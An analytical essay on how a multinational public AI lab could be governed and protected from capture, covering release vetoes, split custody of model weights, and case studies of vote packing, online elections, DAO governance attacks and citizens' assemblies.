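Suppose a lab with seven member states finishes a model on 1 March and its director wants to sell access to it. A scientific board of nine researchers checks whether the lab's tests were sound. A safety board of five decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The council of states votes last, and each body has 30 days to decide.

| | Can start a release | Can delay it | Can veto it | Can appeal |
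|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | Yes, by not proposing it | In effect | Yes, against a safety veto |
| Scientific board | No | Yes, once, by 30 days for more tests | No | No |
| Safety board | No | Only within its 30 days | Yes | No |
| Council of states | No | Only within its 30 days | Yes | No |

The scientific board finds that the lab tested the model's skill at cyberattacks only in English, and asks for more tests. The safety board then refuses the release. The director appeals to three outside judges, who may check only whether the safety board followed its procedures and considered the evidence. They cannot replace its judgement with their own, because that power would make them the most valuable people to influence. If they reject the appeal, the release fails, because the council can block a model the safety board has approved but cannot overturn a refusal.

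The charter also has to define "release". If the word covers only sales to the public, a member's intelligence agency could ask the director for early access "for testing" and none of the three bodies would vote on it. The definition should therefore cover any access from outside the lab, including by a member government.

One state could still place people on all three bodies without breaking a rule. It could send a delegate to the council, nominate two scientists of undisputed expertise from its national laboratory, and offer its recently retired head of cybersecurity as chair of the safety board. The other governments would accept the chair because they had no candidate as good. The state might also lend the lab the officials who write the papers for all three bodies.

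The lab could limit each state to two of the 14 seats on the expert boards, and require both to be on the same board. It would need to consider members' employers and research funding as well as their nationality, since a Dutch scientist may depend on French grants. However, such quotas can exclude the best candidate and encourage members to see themselves as national representatives. The safety board would also need its own budget and computing time, or the council could weaken it without overruling it.

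### The Centre for Future Generations' design

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* gives the highest-level decisions to a Member Representative Board. Each member state would nominate one political representative, whom a supermajority would have to approve, and the European Commission might have a seat to break ties. CFG suggests weighting the votes partly by investment. The board would appoint and replace the executive director, set the terms of membership, and approve major decisions to scale up models or distribute them.

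Two expert boards would report to the states' board. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the lab's most important decisions, publish part of its findings and advise on the first research programmes. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the states' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on training and release, help the managers write the lab's safety rules and check whether the managers followed them. The states' board would appoint the Scaling and Deployment Board's members at staggered intervals. The executive director would run the lab day to day and could dismiss the other four directors.

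CFG prefers politicians to scientists on the top board because AI is already political. In its view, a board that only looked neutral would open "the way for backdoor influence". This is reasonable, since citizens can at least see which government a delegate serves. But the top board would have no formal outside oversight, and it would appoint or approve the members of both expert boards. A group of states that controlled the top board could gradually fill the expert boards with people the group favored.

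The expert boards are also advisory, so the design mostly gives one powerful board better information. However, the states' board is supposed to approve scaling and release decisions "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". If only that expert board could propose a release, it could block one by not proposing it. CFG probably did not intend this, because it describes the board's recommendations as advice, but a founding treaty could easily give the board this power.

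Under CFG's proposal, companies would advise the lab but have no executive power. They could invest at the start or pay for particular programmes, sometimes contributing staff or data in return for part of the intellectual property. The lab would publish the weights of safer models, license the weights of some riskier models to qualified companies in exchange for programme funding, and keep the most dangerous models on its own systems.

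| Channel of influence | Protection in CFG's design | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Only public representatives vote, and major decisions need a weighted supermajority | States that invest more may get more votes |
| Money | Most of the initial funding comes as upfront commitments | Companies can choose which programmes to fund |
| Appointments | Staggered terms on the expert boards | The states' board appoints or approves both expert boards |
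| Territory | Less sensitive research takes place in several countries | Sensitive research takes place at one central site |
| Supplies | The lab does some hardware research | Data centre companies are both funders and suppliers |
| Information | Independent experts audit the lab | Companies can place staff in programmes |

The design gives private investors no vote and improves the flow of information to the states. It does much less to limit the influence that comes from providing money and supplies. CFG recognises that states with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries, and wants to keep their delegates out of daily decisions. But it would let countries that host computing centres pay for their own infrastructure, which would give them the power of both funder and host.

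CFG commissioned the advocacy group The Good Lobby to compare six existing legal models. The group recommended a Joint Undertaking, the same type of EU body as EuroHPC, because it can combine public and private money. Its board can be entirely public. The group also chose it for speed, since EuroHPC started work ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years. But EuroHPC has had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

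The Joint Undertaking form gives EU governments a further route to control. The Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote, establishes a Joint Undertaking by regulation and can amend that regulation. CFG wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, but none of them has a vote in the Council. Even if they prevailed on the lab's own board, EU governments could then change the lab's rules.

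### Splitting the key to a model's weights

Joint custody backs a rule requiring agreement with a technical obstacle. The lab encrypts a model's weights, splits the key into *n* shares and gives one to each holder. Any *k* holders can combine their shares to recover the key, while *k* − 1 holders learn nothing about it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 12 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The lab draws the line *y* = 12 + 5*x* and gives each holder one of its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can find its height at *x* = 0, which is 12. One holder alone can't, because countless lines pass through a single point. To require five holders, the lab uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers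 and a form of arithmetic that stops holders from guessing the key.

If each of the seven founding states that the Élysée lists for EFAI held a share of the key and any five could unlock a model, three refusals would keep it locked. Finland, Luxembourg and Poland could block access together, although they have only about 16% of the seven countries' population. In general, if any *k* of *n* states can unlock a model, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block access. Requiring all seven shares would let any one state block access and would make delays much more common. If each government had a 90% chance of responding on a given day, independently of the others, at least five would respond on about 97% of days, but all seven on only 48%.

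The safeguard fails if five holders collude. They could combine their shares in private, and the other two might never find out, because combining the shares leaves no record. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, so the lab could store those files separately and log every request for them. That would help against five officials acting in secret, but much less if one of their governments hosts the storage site.

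Joint custody also stops working once an unlocked copy exists. If five states agree to unlock a model for a week of safety tests and an engineer copies it on the second day, whoever receives the copy can use it without anyone's permission, even if the states later withdraw their consent.

Researchers have looked for ways to keep control shared even while a model is running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes dividing each of a model's parameters into shares, so that all the parties must take part in training or using the model. It lists a working demonstration as a task for future research. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) rules out computing on encrypted or divided numbers for training large models because it is very slow.

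A cheaper method gives different parts of the model to different parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which an internationally monitored data centre would run a small but essential part, perhaps a single layer, and other sites would run the rest. No site would need the whole model, and the monitored centre could stop anyone from running the full model by refusing to run its part. But a state that held all the other layers could try to train a replacement for the missing one, so the protection would last only as long as the state was unable to do this.

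### Packing the votes on Office Open XML

Separate bodies and double thresholds give little protection if one party can add voters to those bodies. The best-documented case in computing is the vote on Office Open XML, the file format Microsoft developed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for fast-track approval.

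According to ISO (2008), approval required at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries to be positive and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be negative. Neither test counted abstentions. A country could move from observer to participant at short notice, and Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, reports that 11 did so in the two weeks before voting closed on 2 September 2007. Nine voted yes, one no, and one abstained. Edge, who opposed the format, acknowledges that he could only speculate about whether Microsoft was behind this.

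The format failed both tests, with 17 of 32 participating votes (53%). Without the newcomers, it would have had eight of 22 (36%) and still failed.

In Sweden the new voters were companies. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reports that 23 members joined the national standards institute's process, some as late as the day before the vote. The entrance fee was $2,500, according to Edge. The committee backed OOXML by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies to ask them to take part, and had mentioned marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft wrote in *Open XML* that the employee had withdrawn the offer within hours and that it had not affected the vote. It added that IBM had recruited companies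 to vote against the format and that Google had also joined late.

The institute annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained. The official reason for the annulment was that one participant had voted twice, as Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid* reports. Recruiting 23 new voters had not broken the rules, but the institute later required members to take part in the work before they could vote.

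Countries then had a chance to change their votes. They had submitted 3,500 comments on a draft of more than 6,000 pages. At a five-day meeting in February 2008, delegates discussed the main issues and settled the rest by vote. Over the next 30 days, enough countries changed their votes for the format to pass, by 24 to 8 with 9 abstentions among participating members, according to BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*. If the newcomers voted as they had in 2007, the format would have passed without them, with 15 votes of 22, so packing was probably not decisive in the end. Changes to the text won over some countries, but Norway's standards body switched from no to yes although most of its technical committee objected.

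Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. According to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*, written by a lawyer whose firm represented the group behind a rival format, none of the appeals won the two-thirds support it needed on the technical boards of ISO and its sister body, the IEC. The objectors therefore had to persuade two organisations to find fault with their own procedure.

The top body of a public lab with seven member states is harder to pack, because a company can't add a voting member for $2,500. The lab's expert panels and working groups are more vulnerable. The lab could fix the list of voters on the day someone submits a proposal, and require a year of active participation before anyone new can vote. A company could still prepare two years ahead, but it would have to pay its people to do useful work in the meantime.

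### Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, makes packing less useful by not counting votes. It has no formal members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The group's chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus". Under IETF guidance from 2014, a group can reach rough consensus even if some people remain unhappy, provided it has properly considered each objection. A hundred supporters may not be enough if five opponents have found a flaw that nobody has answered, and another hundred with no new arguments should make no difference.

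This gives the chairs a lot of discretion, so the IETF lets participants appeal to its steering group and then to the Internet Architecture Board. A nominating committee chooses most members of both bodies. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members by lot from experienced volunteers, and no more than two can have the same employer, however many volunteers that employer puts forward. A lab could use the same method to choose the people who appoint its safety board.

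Companies still have considerable influence at the IETF because they employ most of the participants. The economist Timothy Simcoe found that its standards took longer to produce between 1993 and 2003, and linked the delay to commercial conflicts as businesses moved onto the internet. Companies can also influence standards through their products. Google was already using QUIC, its method for speeding up web connections, in its browser and servers when it brought the design to the IETF in 2015. Few rivals could have tested an alternative on so many users. But the IETF changed the design substantially before publishing a standard in 2021, including replacing Google's encryption with its own.

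The evidence suggests that rough consensus reduces the advantage of greater numbers more than the advantage of greater resources. Less is also at stake in IETF decisions than in releasing a model, because companies can ignore a standard they dislike, whereas nobody can take back published model weights. A lab could use rough consensus on its scientific board to judge whether a test was sound. Using it for the final decision on release would be riskier, because a chair who misjudged the level of agreement could not undo the mistake.

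### The cost in time

If every stage in the example above takes its full 30 days, the review lasts 150 days. The model that the lab finished on 1 March reaches customers on 29 July at the earliest, even if the director wins the appeal. The Oxford memo puts some open models only about three months behind closed ones, so by then customers might be able to download a similar model for free. Funders that wanted faster releases would then have a good argument for abolishing one of the boards.

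More vetoes also mean that more good models get rejected. If three bodies must all approve a release, each approves 90% of the models that deserve it, and their mistakes are independent, then 73% of those models get through. International bodies can also become slower as they add members. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to negotiate tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 took 91 months in the round that began in 1986.

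The lab could shorten the review to about 90 days, including the extra tests and the appeal, by having all three bodies work at once. Shorter deadlines would help too, but the charter has to specify what happens when a body misses one. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a party that wants the release needs only to keep the safety board from meeting, and a party that opposes the release can use the same tactic if a missed deadline counts as refusal.

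CFG proposes adding checks only when models pass capability thresholds the lab set in advance. Most releases could then get a quick review, and the full procedure would apply to perhaps one model a year. This is probably the most practical way to reduce the delay, but it gives a lot of power to whoever measures the model. A director under pressure from a large funder could choose easier tests to keep the result just below the threshold. The safety board would therefore need to choose the tests itself and be able to order a full review of any model within a few days of seeing the results.

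## Votes by citizens, users and token holders

Even if a safety board picks its own tests, the governments that run the lab still appoint its members. If all seven governments want something their citizens would reject, such as secret early access for their police forces, their appointees are unlikely to stop them. Some designs therefore give votes directly to citizens, to users of a service or to anyone who buys a voting token.

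Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials decide AI policy in private meetings, and wants a system that is at least representative, transparent and accountable. A large electorate also looks difficult to capture, because a funder can easily contact seven ministers individually, but not the roughly 270 million people who live in EFAI's seven countries.

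Any vote by citizens, users or token holders needs rules on who may vote, how to prevent double voting and vote selling, and who writes the question. One weak rule can undermine the vote even if the others are sound. For example, a lab could check every voter's passport but let its largest funder draft both of the policies on the ballot.

### Facebook's turnout threshold

In 2009, after many users protested against new terms of service, Facebook promised them a vote on rule changes, and they went on to vote three times. A proposed change would go to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part.

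| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | over 600,000 | 0.32% | 60 million | about 75% for the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for the old rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% for the old rules |

Facebook adopted the new rules every time. In 2009 it waived the threshold and called the result valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012, when 297,883 people voted to keep the old rules, Facebook treated the result as advisory because turnout was below 30%. It did the same in December, after making what Schrage (2012) described in *Our Site Governance Vote* as substantial efforts to tell users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. The December changes, which 589,141 people voted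 against, included ending user votes.

Facebook said in 2009 that it would consider lowering the threshold for a binding vote (ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*), but it was still 30% three years later. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, but because Facebook had grown, a binding result now required around 300 million votes by the Daily Dot's count. That was more than twice as many as Americans had cast in the presidential election a month earlier. The privacy group EPIC complained that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet (eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*).

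Facebook also controlled what users voted on. They could choose the old documents or the new ones but could not amend either, so no one could vote to adopt the new privacy rules and keep the user votes. Researchers had already called the process "democracy theatre" in 2009, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

Still, a turnout threshold helps prevent a small, organized group from deciding a vote. If a public lab had 50 million users and 0.07% of them voted, a funder that persuaded 40,000 of its own employees to take part could outvote everyone else. A lab could keep the threshold but send the question to an independent body, instead of back to the managers, when turnout falls short. The managers would then gain nothing from low turnout.

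### ICANN's election of directors

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. In October 2000 it let internet users elect five of its 19 directors. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register for free. To make duplicate registrations harder, ICANN sent each applicant a code by post, which they had to enter online.

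ICANN had hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 members. More than 158,000 people applied, 76,502 activated their membership and 34,035 voted. Turnout was 44%, far above the 13–18% that the company running the ballot usually saw in private elections, according to ICANN (2000).

National campaigns had brought in many of these members. Computerworld's *ICANN closes off membership scramble* reported 38,931 applicants from Japan, where a membership drive had begun, 33,670 from China and 9,193 from Taiwan. These made up about half the total. ICANN's small staff could process at most 200 applications an hour, so it limited access to the website, and some people who tried to register near the deadline never got in. Campaigns that signed up supporters early therefore had an advantage over individuals who heard about the election late.

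Each region elected one director.

| Region | Members | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes that guaranteed a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% | 8,873 |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% | 5,655 |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% | 1,725 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% | 702 |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 41% | 66 |

The Carter Center, the American organisation that observed the vote, explains in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* that the organisers had worried about a company or a well-organised group winning all five seats on the global institution's board. They created regional seats mainly to give every part of the world a director, but they also hoped these seats would make such a sweep harder. But regional seats also made the African one very easy to win. An African vote carried about 136 times the weight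 of one from Asia and the Pacific, and a candidate could have won the seat with the support of 66 friends.

The Carter Center considered the election largely open, competitive and transparent, but found that weaknesses in registration made it "virtually impossible" to assess the integrity of the voters' list. A code sent by post can confirm that someone receives mail at an address, but not how many of the names registered there belong to real people.

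Nominations for ICANN's election were more open than the choice of questions in Facebook's votes. An ICANN-appointed committee chose 18 candidates, and members could add others endorsed by 2% of the members in their region and by at least 20 people. This allowed critics of ICANN to run. One of them, the American engineer Karl Auerbach, won the North American seat (Associated Press, 2000).

The elected directors were too few to protect the elections. In November 2001 the *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001), by ICANN's At-Large Study Committee, proposed limiting the vote to people who held domain names, which would have made fake voters more expensive but left out most internet users. The board rejected elections altogether at a meeting in Ghana on 14 March 2002. A forum post from the same day, richard04's *ICANN reject public elections to its Board as "invalid" and "unrepresentative"*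 (2002), quotes the board's concerns about the "fairness, representativeness, validity and affordability" of global online voting. Auerbach (2002), in *Diary*, complained that the public had not seen the resolutions beforehand and that directors had received most of them only a few hours before the meeting. As an elected director, Auerbach had a stake in the outcome, and the board's concerns about validity matched what the observers had found.

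ICANN replaced the elections with an advisory committee, and since 2010 organised user groups have chosen one voting director. Those groups had only that one vote when investors tried to buy the .org registry in 2019. At both Facebook and ICANN, people the voters had not elected could abolish the vote, and did so within four years of introducing it.

### Votes for sale on a blockchain

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) avoids the problem of duplicate voters by counting tokens instead of people. Its members hold digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers maintain. Each token usually carries one vote, so someone who divides 100 tokens among ten false names still has 100 votes. If a proposal passes, software can carry it out automatically, including any payments from the organisation's treasury. But tokens are for sale, so anyone with enough money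 can buy a majority.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost its treasury this way in April 2022. Halborn's *The Beanstalk Hack* explains that an emergency rule let two-thirds of the votes approve and carry out a proposal after 24 hours. The attacker filed two proposals that would empty the treasury, waited a day, and then took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the software cancels the transaction, so lenders need no security and will lend huge sums to strangers.

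According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the attacker borrowed $1.04 billion. Depositing the money in Beanstalk immediately gave the attacker enough votes for a supermajority. The attacker then approved the proposals, took the treasury and repaid the loan, in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The developers could do little except offer a bounty for the return of 90% of the money, an offer that Morris (2022) reported two days later in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*.

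Two ordinary rules would have prevented this, one counting only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared and the other delaying every payment for a few days after the vote. Beanstalk's emergency procedure had removed the delay. A lab's charter could have a similar weakness if it let the director skip the usual checks in a crisis and also decide what counted as a crisis.

The lending organisation Compound did delay execution, but a patient buyer still won a vote there in July 2024. The Golden Boys, a group led by an investor known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product the group had designed. Critics said the group had bought large numbers of votes on the open market. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reported that the proposal passed on a Sunday by 682,191 votes to 633,636.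 Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

At that price, the winning votes were worth about $33 million and the margin of victory about $2.3 million. The winners kept their tokens and could sell them later, so the votes cost them only whatever value the tokens lost in the meantime. Humpy's side had followed the rules, and it presented the plan as a way to earn a return for all token holders. But the delay gave its opponents time to organise. They discussed letting a committee cancel approved proposals, and within two days the two sides reached a truce and Humpy's side dropped the plan.

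Recent studies suggest that Compound's small electorate is typical. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (*Systematizing DAO Governance*, 2026) examined 54 DAOs in which token holders can delegate their votes to a representative. Median turnout was 4.3% of all tokens. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 98%. The largest delegate could meet the minimum turnout alone in about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could measure this. Madhwal and colleagues caution that this does not prove that anyone has captured these organisations. Their sample also leaves out DAOs that vote entirely off the blockchain.

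Low turnout makes control cheap to buy. Suppose a lab's voting tokens are worth €10 billion in total, and the holders of 4.3% of them normally vote. A newcomer who bought slightly more than €430 million of tokens could outvote all the usual voters. Other holders might start voting in response, as some of Compound's did, but they would have to notice the threat in time.

Some safeguards against vote buying concentrate voting power further. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Many of these DAOs require holders to register or lock up their tokens before voting. Locking keeps out short-term vote buyers, but it also deters honest holders who may need their money. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that required registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Five DAOs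 had also counted votes from tokens that their intended recipients had not yet earned.

Insiders have an advantage too. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on democracy in DAOs, cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.5% of them, developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes to decide matters alone. The review also cites evidence that managers of proposals traded on what they knew and beat the market by 9.5%. An AI lab's staff would know far more than its token holders about what a new model could do.

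### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting limits how much influence money can buy by charging more for each extra vote on the same question. Every voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question takes *n*² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. The tenth vote alone takes 19 credits, so people will buy it only if they care a great deal about the question. A voter who cares mildly about many questions can spread credits across them.

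Under ordinary token voting, someone with 100 credits has as many votes as 100 people with one credit each. Under quadratic voting, the rich voter gets 10 votes and the 100 people get 100 between them. The rich voter would need 10,000 credits to match them.

Quadratic voting works only if the organisers know each voter's real identity. Someone who divides *B* credits equally among *k* false identities gets √(*B*/*k*) votes from each, for a total of √(*kB*).

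| Identities sharing 100 credits | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

With 100 identities, the rich voter again gets one vote per credit. If the lab hands out credits free, false identities give an even greater advantage, because each one receives its own credits. A hundred of them with 100 credits each would have 1,000 votes in total.

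Collusion defeats quadratic voting even when every voter is real. A funder can give credits to 100 employees and tell them how to vote, with the same effect as using 100 false names. Voters can also trade votes. Suppose France cares only about the site of a data centre and Poland only about a training programme, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each gets 10 votes on its own question, the square root of the credits it spends. If each instead spends 50 credits on each question, together they get about 14 votes on both questions for the same total credits.

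Secret ballots help against bribery because a buyer can't check how the seller voted, but many blockchain votes are public. The Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 to rank spending bills. Nobody could use a false identity because the members all knew each other, but such a group can also trade favours easily. A lab might use the method to learn which research programmes its members care about most, but it would be a risky way to decide whether to release a model.

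### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly replaces the mass electorate with a small random sample. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, then draw perhaps 150 of those who accept so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 such processes worldwide.

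Choosing an assembly by lottery makes it hard to buy its support beforehand. Suppose a company's advertising has won over 30% of the population. If organisers draw 150 people at random and all of them accept, the chance that most support the company is less than one in a million. But most people decline the invitation. If the company's supporters were twice as likely as others to accept, they would make up 46% of the volunteers, and the chance of a majority would rise to about 15%. Matching the group to the population by age and education would not correct this, because the bias is in opinions.

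An assembly is cheap to bribe once the organisers have drawn the names. Bribing a majority of 150 members, or 76 people, at €50,000 each would cost €3.8 million, less than 1% of a lab's monthly spending of €480 million. Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping the names secret until the first meeting and using secret ballots.

An assembly drawn from EFAI's seven countries in proportion to population would include about 46 Germans, but Luxembourg would be entitled to only 0.4 of a seat. A minimum of five members per country would fix that but cause some overrepresentation, as ICANN's regions did. Language differences seem manageable, since EU institutions have completed ten panels with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens from across the Union, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery.

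Organisers and experts influence members more subtly than a briber would. Someone has to write the question, choose the witnesses and draft the text that members vote on. If an assembly hears from four engineers who consider a model safe and one who doesn't, most members will probably approve it, even though nobody has pressured them.

Funders can shape the question put to a citizens' assembly before its members are chosen by lottery. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises an OpenAI-funded call for research on democratic input to AI. The call favoured polite discussion among representative people about issues that AI labs find troublesome to settle themselves, rather than about whether OpenAI should have so much power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more generally that research on AI and democracy, some of it funded by AI labs, concentrates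 too much on lotteries and deliberation. Neither objection shows that an assembly would reach a bad answer, but a lab that picks the topics can consult the public for years without risking its own control.

### Proposals for AI assemblies

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would keep the assembly away from both labs and governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), her September essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. In this game from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare because the others might leave first. The stag represents a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

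On this view, labs and governments would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Such trust requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the labs engage them and they apply the labs' own risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

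The diagnosis is persuasive, but such independence would be hard to achieve. Drawing members by lot in China would require the cooperation of the Chinese government, which could influence who took part. If neither labs nor states paid, the money would probably come from foundations, some of which, including OpenAI's own, hold much of their wealth in AI shares. The assembly would also depend on evaluators to explain their findings. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to world population, only about 42 would be Americans, so the US government has little reason to let it decide anything.

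An earlier plan asks for less independence at the start. In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed three stages:

- AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months.
- People from many countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators.
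- National assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly, which the United Nations would convene and which could replace the draft.

The chatbots reach more people than any government does, but this stage gives the companies that own them a great deal of power. Landemore acknowledges that model outputs can reflect more extreme values than those of the people consulted and can understate moral differences. The later stages are supposed to correct this, but much of a first draft tends to survive revision, and the companies would have overseen this one. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments find embarrassing to violate.

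In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that has worked with Anthropic, suggests that AI companies create a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public who would take turns serving. The council could have a seat on the company's board or a contract that guarantees its independence. Separate "evaluation juries" of experts would score how serious a model's social harms were. An outside organisation could also hold a golden share, which would give it the right to block specific violations of the company's mission.

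These options differ in strength. In a lab with seven member states, a council with one board seat would have one vote in eight. It could read the board's papers and alert the public, but the states could always outvote it. A golden share would let the council block a decision alone, if the charter listed the violations clearly enough. An evaluation jury's score would need to trigger a consequence, such as an automatic 60-day delay for any model rated severe, or the board could ignore the score.

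### Whether anyone follows the advice

Governments have closely followed the advice of some citizens' assemblies. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens voted in 2017 to allow abortion for any reason, and 66% of voters in a 2018 referendum chose to lift the constitutional ban. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in 2020 that authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data. Governments that ignore an assembly's advice are probably less likely to publish what they did with it, so the true share may be lower.

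Other governments have kept ways to avoid adopting what citizens' assemblies recommended. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system. About 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, but the government had required 60%. France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020, most of which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that more than 60% have been implemented, but in 2021 the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals. Both assessments could be right if the 60% includes proposals that the government weakened.

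AI companies have sought public input but mostly kept the decisions for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a model on them, and in some areas it was less biased than the standard one. But Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with a few outside experts and input from the model itself. OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input in 2023, but in Landemore's view they fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Meta's largest forum brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and Landemore is still asking the company to make such forums permanent.

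A public lab could bind itself more tightly by agreeing in advance how it must respond to a citizens' assembly's recommendations. Its charter might give the council of states 60 days to accept a recommendation or to reject it by a two-thirds vote and publish its reasons. This would work best for questions that citizens can settle before a crisis. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests that assemblies set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and later judge whether the officials kept to them.

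The German-speaking part of Belgium has gone further in taking the agenda away from politicians. Since 2019 a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the topics for its assemblies, and the regional parliament must explain any refusal to follow their recommendations. In a lab, a council like this could ask whether one funder had too much influence, a question the director would be unlikely to propose. But the region has only about 80,000 people, and its parliament can repeal the ordinary decree that created the system.

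## Locking the rules and holding an insulated lab to account

Other safeguards can be as easy to repeal as German-speaking Belgium's citizens' council. A charter can deny investors a vote, cap each state's votes and give a safety board a veto, but whoever can amend the charter can remove all three in one meeting. Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than ordinary rules.

### Five kinds of lock

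| Lock | Who can change or lift it | Who can usually sue | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Holders of the voting shares, often with the board | Shareholders, directors | Days to weeks |
| Golden share | The holder | The holder | A day, if the holder agrees |
| Asset lock | Parliament, sometimes a regulator or court | A regulator or attorney general | Months to years |
| National statute | Parliament | People the statute affects, sometimes a regulator | Days to years |
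| Treaty | Member states, often after ratification | Usually only member states | One year to decades |

A company charter can protect a minority of owners from the majority, but it can't preserve the company's purpose if all the owners want to change it. British law lets a company entrench a rule by requiring, say, 90% of the votes to change it, but the owners can still change it by unanimous agreement. Seven states that held every vote in a lab could therefore agree to sell some of those votes to an investor if they ran out of money.

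A golden share gives its holder a veto, usually with no claim on profits, but the veto works only if the holder is willing to use it. The British government privatised the carmaker Jaguar in 1984 and kept a golden share that could block a takeover until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government gave up its veto a year early.

EU law also restricts governments' golden shares. In 2003, the Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted investment from other countries. The court had accepted Belgium's golden shares in gas companies in 2002 because the minister could oppose only specific decisions, had to act within a deadline and had to give reasons that a court could review. A government's veto over a lab in the EU would probably need similar limits.

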